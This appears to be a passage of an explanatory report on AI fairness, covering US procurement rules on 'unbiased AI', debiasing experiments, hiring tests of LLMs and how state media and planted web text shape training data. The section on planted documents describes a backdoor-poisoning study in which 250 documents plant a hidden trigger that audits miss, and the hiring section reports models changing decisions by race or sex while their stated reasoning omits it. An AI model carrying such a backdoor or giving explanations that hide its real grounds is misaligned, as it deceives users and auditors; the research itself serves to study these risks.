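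*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. A tool that passed every test on a list could still treat the groups differently in some way that nobody had listed. For example, two groups could have the same average score while one group's scores cluster in the middle and the other's lie at the extremes. Approximate fairness is also still possible under this result, because a developer can remove some of the information about group membership and still have data that predicts well.

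### Political neutrality in US government contracts

Political slant is harder to define than a hiring gap. Researchers can measure which way a chatbot's answers lean, but someone has to decide where the middle is. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and to admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

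The order cites three incidents as its reasons. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to misgender anyone, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Trump argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI, but as a customer it shouldn't pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This is reasonable for these incidents, because a false picture of the Founding Fathers is a factual error whatever the developer's motive, and granting a request for every race but one is a bias.

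The order is less convincing as a general standard. The only dogma it names is DEI, which it defines to include concepts that social scientists study, such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". If a user asks a chatbot whether employers discriminate, a truthful answer might mention the experiment in which employers called back far more white applicants than equivalent black ones. An official could call that answer either accurate or ideological.

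The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, gave agencies their instructions in December 2025. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable-use rules, a summary of the model and its tests, user guidance and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask how the vendor trained the model, what hidden instructions it gets and how it did on bias tests. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and exempted national security systems. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

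OMB's memo sets no score that a model has to reach. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, makes this point in its title. The memo's main example of a bias test is the prompt pair, two requests that differ only in their politics, such as one for a speech supporting a tax cut and one for a speech opposing it. Such a test would have caught the model that refused to celebrate one race. It works less well on questions of fact. If two parties make opposite claims about last year's unemployment and one of them is right, a truthful chatbot has to treat the claims differently.

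Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim of unbiased government AI but thinks the White House memo won't achieve it, because vendors test their own models and users' complaints usually go to the vendor. Agencies also need to change existing contracts, which most of the big developers already had, only "to the extent practicable". She also objects to uneven enforcement. Her organisation and others told OMB that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, broke the neutrality rule by producing conspiracy theories and Holocaust-denial talking points, but the administration kept expanding Grok's use.

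### From a list of principles to "reasonable efforts"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, had to turn the principles into contract language. It published a draft clause in March 2026 and a revised one in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The second draft drew more than 75 comments, many of them hostile. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it irrational to hold a company that supplies a platform responsible for everything another company's model does. A coalition of contractors wrote that firms in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

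GSA conceded much of this in the final clause, which became mandatory on 19 October 2026 and drops the list of principles and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. They must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias in the model's output. But GSA kept the right to test models for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. It also widened its power to suspend a model. The June draft allowed suspension until the vendor had dealt with the problem, whereas the final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time".

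The clause is not permanent yet. GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations, and the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that a formal rulemaking will follow.

The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original wording. On 20 October 2026 its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent buyers templates for writing the Unbiased AI Principles into contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory but each part of the department can adapt the language to its own purchases. The department had also ordered "benchmarks for model objectivity" within 90 days. A critic in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge".

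Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the loss of the list with "Hallelujah". She said the changes show how "unworkable" the requirement is, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). People who dislike DEI have said much the same. The American Bazaar quotes Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, who also called neutrality in AI unworkable. He expects AI companies to end up "changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment".

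Civil-liberties groups worry most about that pressure. Within days of Trump's order, the Brennan Center (2025), a legal research institute, warned that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants the government to test models for bias. But she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears the phrase could become a pretext for rejecting companies whose models produce output officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for this than the drafts did, though an official could still use it "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

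These are predictions about a clause that has been in force for only a few weeks. If they come true, the rules will have moved the bias, because a developer's staff will have less freedom to slant a model and the officials who decide what counts as ideological will have more.

### Choosing a standard

Somebody therefore has to choose the standard, for a hiring tool as much as for a chatbot. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A system's purpose still rules out some standards. She finds demographic parity suitable for hiring or college admissions, but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend. A court that jails people based on a score has good reason to watch false positives. If a school uses a model to offer tutoring, as in one of Bell and colleagues' examples, missing a struggling student is the worse mistake, so the school should compare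 how many struggling students the model misses in each group.

A choice can also be bad because it relies on inaccurate records. Suppose group B really has 50 qualified people, like group A, but biased supervisors gave 30 of them low ratings. The conflict between the measures then comes from the ratings, so the employer should check the ratings before arguing about which measure to equalise.

The timing of the choice also matters, as does whether it binds the person who makes it. A draft EU standard on bias would have developers justify their measures and set their tolerances before testing. A US agency could do the same for political slant by publishing the kinds of prompt pairs it will use and the gap it will accept, then testing Grok and its competitors in the same way. People would still argue about the questions, but vendors could see in advance what their models had to do, and officials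 couldn't change the test after reading an answer they disliked.

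## Does debiasing a model reduce bias overall or move it?

Debiasing means changing a model's data, training, internals or outputs to reduce a measured bias. A developer can change the label that the model learns to predict, give some training records more weight, penalise unequal treatment during training, edit the trained model's internal representations, or tell it in the prompt to be fair. Changing the label has the best record of removing bias, at least where a better label exists. The other methods often reduce the bias they target, but several have left another group worse off or reversed the original bias.

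### Changing the label

To change a label, a developer picks a recorded outcome closer to what the organisation cares about and retrains the model to predict it, changing nothing else. The best-known case is a US health-care algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. At that cut-off, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

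The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted cost, which is generally higher for sicker people, but black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so anyone who tested only those predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

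The researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The black share of patients who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the bias, but no working algorithm produced it. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

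| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of places that go to black patients, and there is little sign that the bias moved elsewhere. White patients lose places to people who are sicker than they are. The new model is worse at finding expensive patients, which matters because the programme is partly meant to save money, but it finds almost as much of the cost that extra care can prevent. The comparison covers only black and white patients, so it could have missed a new bias against another group.

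The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build a better version into a later release. Doctors had done much less to correct the problem. They saw the scores and made most of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

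Changing the label worked because the label was faulty and the hospital already had a better one in its records. Developers can also compare candidate labels before building anything large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that its developers tested on the same three labels using only 1,024 patients. But a city whose only record of inspectors' performance is their supervisors' ratings has no other label to use.

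Courts have this problem too, because they want to predict crime but can only observe arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that removing a variable can help. Suppose two men have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That man has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses neighbourhood as a variable will correctly predict that he is more likely to be arrested again, and a court will wrongly conclude that he is more likely to commit a crime.

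Their rule applies to a variable *Z* that a developer might add to the variables *X* already in the model. Leaving *Z* out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the other way round. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with *Z*. This qualifies the removal view's argument for giving models more data, such as race or sex, since extra data can make a model better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting the true outcome. The rule is hard to use because nobody observes the true outcome, so the developer has to guess whether *Z* is positively or negatively correlated with it.

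### Reweighting data in Amsterdam

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training without changing the labels. Suppose a city has records of 100 Western and 100 non-Western welfare applicants, and its investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. If nationality made no difference, each group would have 50. The developer therefore counts every Western applicant with a problem as 50/40 = 1.25 people, and every non-Western applicant with a problem as 50/60 = 0.83. For applicants without problems, the two weights are swapped. Both groups now have the same weighted rate of problems, so the model is less likely to link problems with nationality or with anything that stands in for it. This makes sense if biased investigators caused the original difference, but if the difference was real, the developer has taught the model something false.

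Amsterdam tried to debias Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and the city wanted to investigate fewer people while catching more errors. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 variables such as assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. It also gave journalists an unusual amount of material and let them run their own tests through the city. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the background.

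The city chose to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It tested the first model on recent applications and also checked its own caseworkers, which few organisations do.

| | Who was more likely to face a wrong flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (by 14%), people without Dutch nationality (by 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
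| Reweighted model, in testing | Nationality gaps almost gone; the gap between men and women remained; the gap between parents and others grew |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

In testing, reweighting did what the city wanted for nationality, but some of the bias moved. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than others to be flagged, and that gap widened. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children. Reweighting also worsened another measure of fairness, the share of flags that were mistaken. Before reweighting, this share was 39.6% for Dutch applicants and 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap grew substantially afterward, an example of the conflict between fairness measures.

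The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It also wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others, the reverse of the first model's bias.

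The evidence doesn't establish that reweighting pushed the bias too far. The reweighted model had looked balanced in testing, so something must have changed between the test and the pilot. Lighthouse Reports can explain the extra flags, but not the reversal. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the cut-off was probably too low. The way bias was measured may also be part of the problem. City staff decided which flags were mistaken, and the city admitted that this judgment was subjective. If staff were quicker to find fault with a migrant's application, fewer of the flags on migrants would count as mistakes.

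The project team wanted another year to improve it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

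In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had told the city to drop the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had also warned that balancing the model by nationality wouldn't guarantee fair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in particular postcodes. His warning applies to any method that equalises results across a few groups chosen in advance.

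Stopping the pilot didn't make the system fair either, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, by June 2025, had postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the choice "a bit like no decision", since the old process has biases of its own. Supporters of the removal view would say that the city could at least measure and adjust the model, while supporters of the relocation view would answer that the model still ended up biased after the city did both.

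### Debiasing language models

Whether debiasing moves bias is a more pressing question for large language models (LLMs), because one model handles every group and topic at once. Researchers often test LLMs with pairs of sentences. For example, one item in the StereoSet collection introduces a Hispanic neighbour, and the model rates possible continuations, including that he doesn't speak English and that he went to college and teaches. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotyped continuation as more likely. A score of 50 is neutral, and a lower score means the model leans towards the anti-stereotype.

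Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one kind of bias affects others. They took ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and tried to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time. They used four techniques:

- Two techniques edit the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes as it reads. The researchers ran pairs such as "He is" and "She is" through the model, subtracted one set of activations from the other and found the main direction in which the pairs differed. They then removed that direction, either from one late layer of the model or from its last five.
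- A third technique, BiasEdit, trains a small helper network to alter some of the model's parameters so that it finds stereotypes and anti-stereotypes equally likely.
- The fourth puts an instruction to avoid stereotypes, with examples, in front of the text.

Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments, each targeting one of four kinds of bias, and scored every experiment on all four. The targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Of the 480 scores for untargeted biases, 31.5% got significantly worse. They think this happens because models don't store gender, race and religion separately. Text about religion also tends to mention ethnicity and gender roles, so changing one disturbs the others.

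These figures are weaker evidence of relocation than they look, because the score mixes bias with coherence. It is

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

where SS is the stereotype score and LMS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a relevant continuation to an irrelevant one. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 gets 72. If an edit lowers its SS to 55 but its LMS to 78, it gets 70.2, so the overall score falls although the model is less biased. Some of the 31.5% will therefore be models that got worse at language, not more prejudiced. The religion test also has only 78 items, so changing the answer to one of them moves its stereotype score by more than a point. On stereotype scores alone, BiasEdit lowered the targeted bias in 72.5% of runs, prompts in 45%, and the two kinds of activation editing in 42.5% and 35%.

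A more recent experiment had better results with a fairness constraint in training. In general, a developer who uses one has the model minimise its prediction errors plus a penalty for treating groups differently. A heavier penalty gives more equal treatment, usually at some cost in accuracy. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, apply a penalty of this kind to finished models. Their method, HEIMAT, first has the model complete sentences that reveal its associations, such as one about the job of a young woman in a hospital. It then generates versions of each sentence that differ only in the group they mention, and retrains the model to minimise

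penalty = (1/*n*) × Σ *D*(*p*ᵢ, *p̄*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the set of probabilities the model gives the next word for group *i*, *p̄* is the average of these sets over all *n* groups, and *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far *p*ᵢ is from *p̄*. If the model gives "nurse" 80% and "doctor" 20% after "woman", and the reverse after "man", the penalty is about 0.19. With a 60%/40% split it is 0.02, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

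Lan and colleagues debiased five models for gender and race only, then tested them on seven other categories, such as religion, age and disability. The debiasing usually reduced bias in these categories too. Of the 35 scores, 26 moved closer to 50, which is neutral, and 9 moved further away. For BERT, an English model, the religion score improved from 71.4 to 43.8, but the age score worsened from 55.2 to 63.2.

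TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, shows why an overall score can mislead. Debiasing moved its overall score from 58.16 to 46.22, which is closer to the neutral 50 but leans slightly towards anti-stereotypes. But the score for sexual orientation went from 47.6, near neutral, to 65.5, while the score for socioeconomic status went from 68.0 to 41.3. Lan and colleagues regard the shift towards anti-stereotypes as expected and beneficial. It is beneficial on average, though a gay user could reasonably disagree, because stereotyping about sexual orientation increased. BERT and its relatives date from around 2019 and are tiny by today's standards, so the results may not carry over to current chatbots.

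Developers can guard against overshooting. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget stereotyped sentences and keep anti-stereotyped ones, treating gender, profession, race and religion together. If a category's stereotype score drops below 50, which is neutral, they swap the two sets and continue training. On the StereoSet benchmark, the overall score of Llama3-8B, a model from 2024, fell from 67.7 to 51.7. All four categories ended within 5 points of neutral, and the model lost almost none of its language ability. BiasEdit, another debiasing method, lowered the same model's stereotype score to 45.2 and reduced its language score by 26 points. Debiasing therefore didn't have to move bias among these four categories, but the experiment can't rule out a shift to categories that StereoSet doesn't cover, such as age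 and disability.

### Why anti-bias prompts fail in hiring

Stereotype scores are a weak guide to how a model would treat a job applicant. A more direct test is to give a model two copies of a CV that differ only in the name or another sign of race or sex, and compare how often it recommends an interview for each. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate closed the gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this for short, artificial prompts, then made the prompts more realistic by adding the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

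With these details, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, although the prompts still contained the same anti-bias instructions. The models favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's gap, for instance, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but came back when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates.

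Such an instruction leaves the information about race and sex in the model and relies on the model to ignore it. Whether the model does so seems to depend on the rest of the prompt in ways that nobody can yet predict. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but the gaps persisted after they deleted it. Hiding names isn't enough either, since models favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically black college. An employer couldn't have spotted the problem by reading the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

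Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, using a gentler method than simply removing a direction. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about, say, men and women, and took the difference between the two averages. After some rescaling, this gives a direction **u** that represents gender. They also computed *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model runs, the edit replaces each activation **v** with

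**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Suppose texts about men average 3 along the gender direction and texts about women average 1. The edit sets every CV to the midpoint, 2, whether it started at 2.8 or 0.9, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Setting the value to zero instead left some models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero is far from the values that normally occur in them.

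The edit kept every gap below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked on the alumni networks, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of artificial examples. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. This is good evidence that internal edits can remove a bias that prompts can't. But Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two sexes, so the edit might have shifted bias to groups they didn't measure. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model can write a prompt but has to rely on the developer for internal edits.

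Tests suggest that newer models have smaller gender gaps, at least in simple comparisons. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares models on pairs of matched CVs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, favoured women by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap, and GLM-5.1, from April 2026, favoured women by 0.7 points. Of 13 models with published gender results, ten favoured women, one favoured men and two showed no significant difference. Several developers' models seem to have shifted from favouring men to favouring women, then most of the way back to neutral, though the comparison doesn't isolate what the developers changed.

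The wording of a job advert can still affect how a model scores candidates of different races. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models scored non-white candidates above white ones when the advert used inclusive language, by up to 2.03 points (Gemma 3). When the advert used language about cultural fit, Mistral scored non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones. Even if a developer balanced a model perfectly on one set of adverts, a recruiter could therefore unbalance it by wording an advert differently.

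Most of this work concerns race and gender, and a model can do well on both while disadvantaging another group. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that, across 29 models, hiring decisions favored women and black candidates but penalized disabled candidates. The study links the influence of these traits to alignment, the training developers use to make models behave as intended. Human employers also discriminate against disabled applicants, so alignment may not have created the penalty. But a developer who checked only race and gender would have missed it, just as Amsterdam missed the effect on parents.

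## Can training data be cleaned when outsiders write it?

LLMs learn mostly from text that their developers didn't write, much of it from the web, where governments, companies and anyone else with a website can publish what suits them. State-controlled media already seem to tilt some models' answers towards the governments behind them, and experiments show that a few hundred planted documents can give a model a hidden fault. Developers can filter the text, record where it came from or change the mix of sources. These measures work best against known false claims. They are less effective against political slant, because whoever chooses the filter or the mix mostly decides which views the model learns from.

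### How web text reaches a model

Collecting training data usually starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, an open archive, has collected pages this way for 18 years. Other groups extract the text and publish it as datasets. A developer combines several of these, filters out spam, duplicates and unwanted sites, and decides how much of each language to include. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word of this text. Later training teaches it how to answer users, which gives the developer's own preferences more influence. After release, many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so they can use pages published the same day.

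Outsiders can influence most of these steps. A government that controls the press decides much of what can be crawled. A website owner can publish thousands of pages, and volunteers can edit Wikipedia. Developers also inherit the choices of the people who compile public datasets. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues explain in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) that the Latvian company Tilde did no crawling for its model of 34 European languages and relied on the compilers to have respected copyright holders' objections. When a chatbot searches the web, anyone who can raise a page's ranking may reach the chatbot's users even if the page isn't in its training data.

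### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, report six studies of how governments influence LLMs through the media they control. The first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open dataset with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. The researchers compared these with news articles scripted by the state and with articles from the Communist Party's study app. They cut each document into five-word sequences and calculated

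similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where **a** and **b** list how often each sequence occurs in two documents. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two articles with 100 different sequences each, 20 of them shared, would just qualify.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee), 24% matched. The project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that 1.64% is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it counts copies of state articles on any website but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site.

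Commercial developers don't disclose their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorized. The researchers gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase and checked whether it could supply the rest. Models completed 3–10% of the phrases from state media, a rate at least as high as for phrases from the general web. The completed phrases were probably in the training data, but the test can't show whether they came from a state newspaper or from a blog that copied it.

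Only the third study changed a model's training data and measured the effect. The researchers took Llama-2-13b, an open model from 2023, and trained it further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: state-scripted news, other state media or ordinary web pages. They then compared its answers about Chinese politics with the original model's. After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese, compared with about half if the training had no effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, while a retrained one called China a democracy.

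*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three kinds of text made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect and ordinary web pages the smallest. This ranking is good evidence that the content of state media matters, since all three versions of the model were trained on extra Chinese text. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar scripts, such as Japanese. The size of the effect is less certain because, as the researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, recently added documents influence a model more than others, and in normal training state media would be mixed in with everything else.

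In the fourth and fifth studies, researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, working blind, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the result was close to chance, so the model wasn't generally more flattering in Chinese. Real users' questions produced the same pattern. These studies show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. Developers' later training could contribute, as could the sincere opinions of people who write in Chinese.

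The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models were more likely to favour the government when answering in the local language than in English. The language made little difference in countries with the freest press. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries with a controlled press may also differ in other ways that affect a model, such as how much people write online.

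The researchers say that no single study proves their claim but that the six together make a compelling case. The case is strong for China, where the experiment, the contents of the dataset and the audits all support it. For Vietnam or Turkmenistan, it rests on the correlation and on the assumption that state media there work as they do in China.

All the commercial models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated the analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The findings held, but some methods changed. *Cross-National Audit* explains that the new comparison leaves out questions a model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. Refusing to discuss a leader may protect that leader, so leaving out refusals could hide some of the slant. Newer models also completed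 more of the state-media phrases. According to *Memorization Evidence*, however, they were allowed answers up to four times as long, and a match anywhere in the answer counted, so the longer limit may explain part of the increase.

A reader of a state newspaper can see who published it. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that "large language models separate the message from the messenger." The team found no evidence that governments had written this material to influence LLMs. Nobody had to abuse control over an AI system to cause the models' bias, so this is not a case of corruption.

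### Planted documents

Someone could also plant text on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much planted text it takes to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents meant to make it write gibberish after the trigger.

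The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In smaller experiments, including one with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, the number of documents also mattered more than the percentage.

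Souly and colleagues didn't test whether planted documents can give a model a political slant, or whether a backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models receive. Their models were also small by current standards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. A slant may well take far more text than a backdoor, because an unusual trigger rarely appears elsewhere in the training data, whereas planted praise of a government competes with everything else people have written about it. But a backdoor would be harder to notice, because someone who audits the model without knowing the trigger will see normal answers.

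### Do chatbots repeat the Pravda network?

The best-known effort to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This practice is now called "LLM grooming". A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that 48.2% of answers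 identified the claim as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in Manchester and Bern, four times from each city, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported disinformation. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support a false claim. Most of the rest warned readers or debunked the claim, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of a set of conflicting reports.

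The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which reputable sources have published little. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that the media had widely debunked. All 34 citations appeared in responses to the first two groups. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, the citations would have appeared for every kind of prompt. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which separates the two.

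The inference about grooming is also doubtful. A search engine is most likely to return a Pravda page when no reputable source has covered the subject, and a network that publishes millions of articles can create such subjects itself. Grooming may therefore work by exploiting these data voids. Lawfare describes a similar process in which fringe sites repeat a story until chatbots pick it up.

NewsGuard's 33% is probably too high for the questions people normally ask. But the 5% comes from 13 English prompts, tested on one day in April 2025 on chatbots that developers have since replaced, and the researchers call the study preliminary. Neither audit can show whether Pravda articles changed what the models learned in training, because the chatbots could also find the articles by searching.

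### Filtering

The simplest filter is a blocklist of websites. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested one on 2,183 search results from January 2024 in nine languages. Human coders had checked whether each page supported a particular pro-Kremlin narrative and judged that 388 did. The researchers also had LLMs read the pages. The LLMs' counts in the table are calculated from their published error rates.

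| Filter | Supporting pages found | Supporting pages missed | Other pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 137 | 251 | About 180 |
| GPT-5-nano | About 295 | About 93 | About 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 268 | About 120 | About 100 |

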